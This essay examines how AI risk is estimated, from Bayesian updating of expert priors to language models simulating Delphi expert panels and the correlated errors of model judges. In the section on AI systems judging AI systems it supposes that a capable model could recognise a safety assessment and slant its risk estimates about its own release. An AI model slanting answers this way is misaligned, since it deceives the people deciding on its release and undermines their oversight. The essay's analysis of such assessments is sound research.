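Suppose a member thinks that a new type of system has either a one in 1,000 or a one in 100 chance of causing serious harm at each release. She considers the two equally likely, so her estimate for the next release is halfway between them, at 0.55 per cent. The panel then releases ten of these systems, and none causes harm. If the lower risk is right, there was a 99.0 per cent chance of this happening. If the higher risk is right, the chance was 90.4 per cent. The probability that the higher risk is right therefore becomes

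(0.5 × 0.904) / (0.5 × 0.904 + 0.5 × 0.990) = 0.48

| Evidence | Probability that the higher risk is right | Estimated chance of harm at the next release |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 0.55% |
| 10 harmless releases | 48% | 0.53% |
| 30 harmless releases | 43% | 0.49% |
| 300 harmless releases | 6% | 0.16% |
| First release causes harm | 91% | 0.92% |

Ten harmless releases hardly change her estimate, because they were likely under both possibilities. A colleague who began 90 per cent sure of the higher risk would still be 89 per cent sure after the same ten releases. At ten releases a year, the first member's confidence in the higher risk would fall to 6 per cent only after thirty years without harm. Until then, the updated figure is essentially the one she gave in the interview.

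Her choice of possibilities also limits what she can learn from the data. If the true risk were one in ten, the calculation could never reach it, however many systems caused harm, because she gave it no probability at the start. She would have to notice that both her possibilities fit the data poorly and start again.

Updating works much better on parts of the problem that researchers can test. Suppose an expert thinks that a safeguard fails in one attack out of ten, and gives that estimate as much weight as ten trials. Testers then make 200 attempts and succeed 60 times. The expert's figure becomes (1 + 60)/(10 + 200), or 29 per cent, which mostly reflects the testers' result. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks partly for this reason. These diagrams show which events depend on which others, so test results or incident reports can update individual links. The updated estimates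 may still be wrong about real attacks, since criminals may try things that the testers didn't.

These networks also need many probabilities. If an event depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, a full table needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask an expert for in an interview. Researchers have therefore begun to ask language models for estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a method by Capstick and others in which a language model generates priors for simple predictive formulas and an expert can add knowledge in ordinary language. They also report that Selby and colleagues found such priors informative but biased towards well-documented situations and inconsistent between models.

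### Language models that play a panel

Researchers can question a language model about a risk as they would interview an expert, but its estimates draw largely on written records. These include experts' opinions as well as papers and incident reports, and it is hard to tell how much each kind of source contributes to an answer.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) simulated a complete expert panel by giving a model five roles, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert received the same evidence and gave an estimate with reasons. The model then acted as a mediator and summarised the spread of estimates and the main arguments without saying whose they were. The simulated experts revised their estimates, and the average became the panel's answer. A human Delphi study with three rounds usually takes three or four months,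 but the simulated version takes minutes.

Lorenz and Fritz could not check the panel's estimates of real harm, so they tested it on known scores from three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the others. They ran the test with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

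BountyBench reports separate results for finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws. Predicting its hidden scores was partly easy, because the average score for each type of task already had a correlation of 0.79 with them. The simulated experts reached about 0.82 when they saw only the numbers, and more than 0.92 when they also had descriptions of the benchmark and the AI systems.

On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative without descriptions and above 0.85 with them. Most of the improvement came from knowing which AI system had produced the hidden score. That is real knowledge, and the improvement shows that the answers depended on the evidence. But the only simple baseline on this benchmark was the average of the remaining scores, which always has a correlation of −1 with the hidden ones because removing a high score lowers the average. Ranking the systems by their results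 on another test would have been a fairer baseline.

One of Lorenz and Fritz's examples shows that a sensible explanation can accompany a bad estimate. A simulated expert reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than two recent Claude models but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", and so estimated its score at about 30 per cent. The other scores the expert mentioned suggest that the benchmark was Cybench, whose developers reported that GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks. If both figures refer to the same test conditions, the estimate was more than twice the true score.

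Even a perfect correlation would not show that the estimates were accurate. Someone who guessed exactly half of every score would get a correlation of 1. Lorenz and Fritz's estimates were generally much closer to the actual scores than that, but they were estimates of benchmark scores rather than harm. To estimate harm, a panel also has to know how many criminals would use the system and how well their victims would defend themselves. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this gap and suggest that controlled attack exercises or long-term comparisons with real incidents could narrow it.

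### What agreement with human experts is worth

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with two panels of human experts from a study that Malcolm Murray and others released in March 2025. The experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from an AI system, given the hardest Cybench task the system could solve. Without AI, the chance was 25 per cent. Across the five tasks, estimates from both people and models generally rose with difficulty.

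The two human panels, A and B, differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from panel A by only 5.0 points, which is the basis for the claim that in one comparison a simulated panel was closer to a human panel than the human panels were to each other. But this means GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from panel B. Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from A and generally higher, while B was generally lower than A, so Opus may have been nearly 30 points from B. A company that used Opus and trusted panel B would have had little reason to think the simulation was accurate.

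On one task, the models' estimates ranged from 51 to 61 per cent and the human panels' from 30 to 39. The human experts had noticed that the first team to solve the task took unusually long for its technical difficulty, so the task was easier than the benchmark's timings suggested. The estimates from the models may have been higher because the models took that timing at face value. One advantage of an interview is that a human panel can object to the question in this way.

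When models and people agree, they may both be wrong for the same reasons. A model learns from reports that security experts write and read, so it could easily pick up their mistaken assumptions. If both estimate a risk at 2 per cent because of the same old report, their agreement shows that the simulated panel reflects expert opinion to some extent, but it adds no evidence that the estimate is accurate.

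The five simulated experts may not give separate opinions. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five roles with five copies of one skilled forecaster, the average estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. They conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than the roles. The small change could also mean that each model gives much the same answer whatever its role, in which case a narrow spread among the five would be a poor measure of uncertainty.

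Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten models that judged other systems' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By the usual formula for combining correlated opinions, ten such judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

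The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer. None of these three studies concerned estimates of catastrophic risk, where there are no right answers to score against. But models would probably not be more independent on a subject with less evidence.

A company might also hope to keep a model of each departing panel member. Lorenz and Fritz mention a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues that tried to make "digital twins" of particular experts and failed. Its simulated panel also tended to give more extreme and more positive ratings than the human panel.

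### AI systems judging AI systems

Jackson and colleagues also object that simulated experts are built from the same kind of technology whose risks they are estimating, a problem they call epistemic circularity. It can arise without any bad intent. If language models all overlook the same weakness in language models, a simulated panel will leave that weakness out of its estimate, and adding more models to the panel won't reveal it.

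A capable system might also recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and slant its answers. A company that asked a system to estimate the danger of releasing that same system would be relying on the system's honesty, which may be one of the things the company needs to assess. There is no sign of this in *Scalable Delphi*, where Opus gave higher estimates of risk than the human experts. But the models in that study were estimating a general danger from hackers, and no release depended on their answers. Using another developer's model would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but not the blind spots that models share.

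Jackson and colleagues do not want to exclude simulated experts, because human experts are so scarce. They favour combining automated estimates with human oversight, and expect policymakers to be more sceptical of machine-generated figures, even good ones. SaferAI used simulated experts for most of its cybercrime models and had one human expert check all of the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect for implausible figures. This check should catch absurd figures, but it is less likely to catch a plausible figure that rests on a mistaken assumption the reviewer shares.

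Simulated experts have one clear advantage over people in that a researcher can ask them the same question a thousand times without tiring them or reminding them of their last answer. She can remove one piece of evidence and see how far the estimate moves. If the estimate of misuse stays at 2 per cent whether or not the file mentions that a safeguard has failed, something is wrong with the estimate. If it jumps to 15 per cent, she has found an assumption to raise with the human panel. She can also reserve the panel's time for the few quantities that matter most, as Lorenz and Fritz suggest, and use simulated estimates for the rest.

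The reasons simulated experts give may be more useful than their numbers. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2025 study of nuclear reactor risks in which Papakonstantinou and colleagues concluded that the AI's answers served as "talking points" for human experts. If a simulated malware analyst suggests a way around a safeguard, the company's testers can try it the same day, and the result will not depend on how well a language model judges risk.
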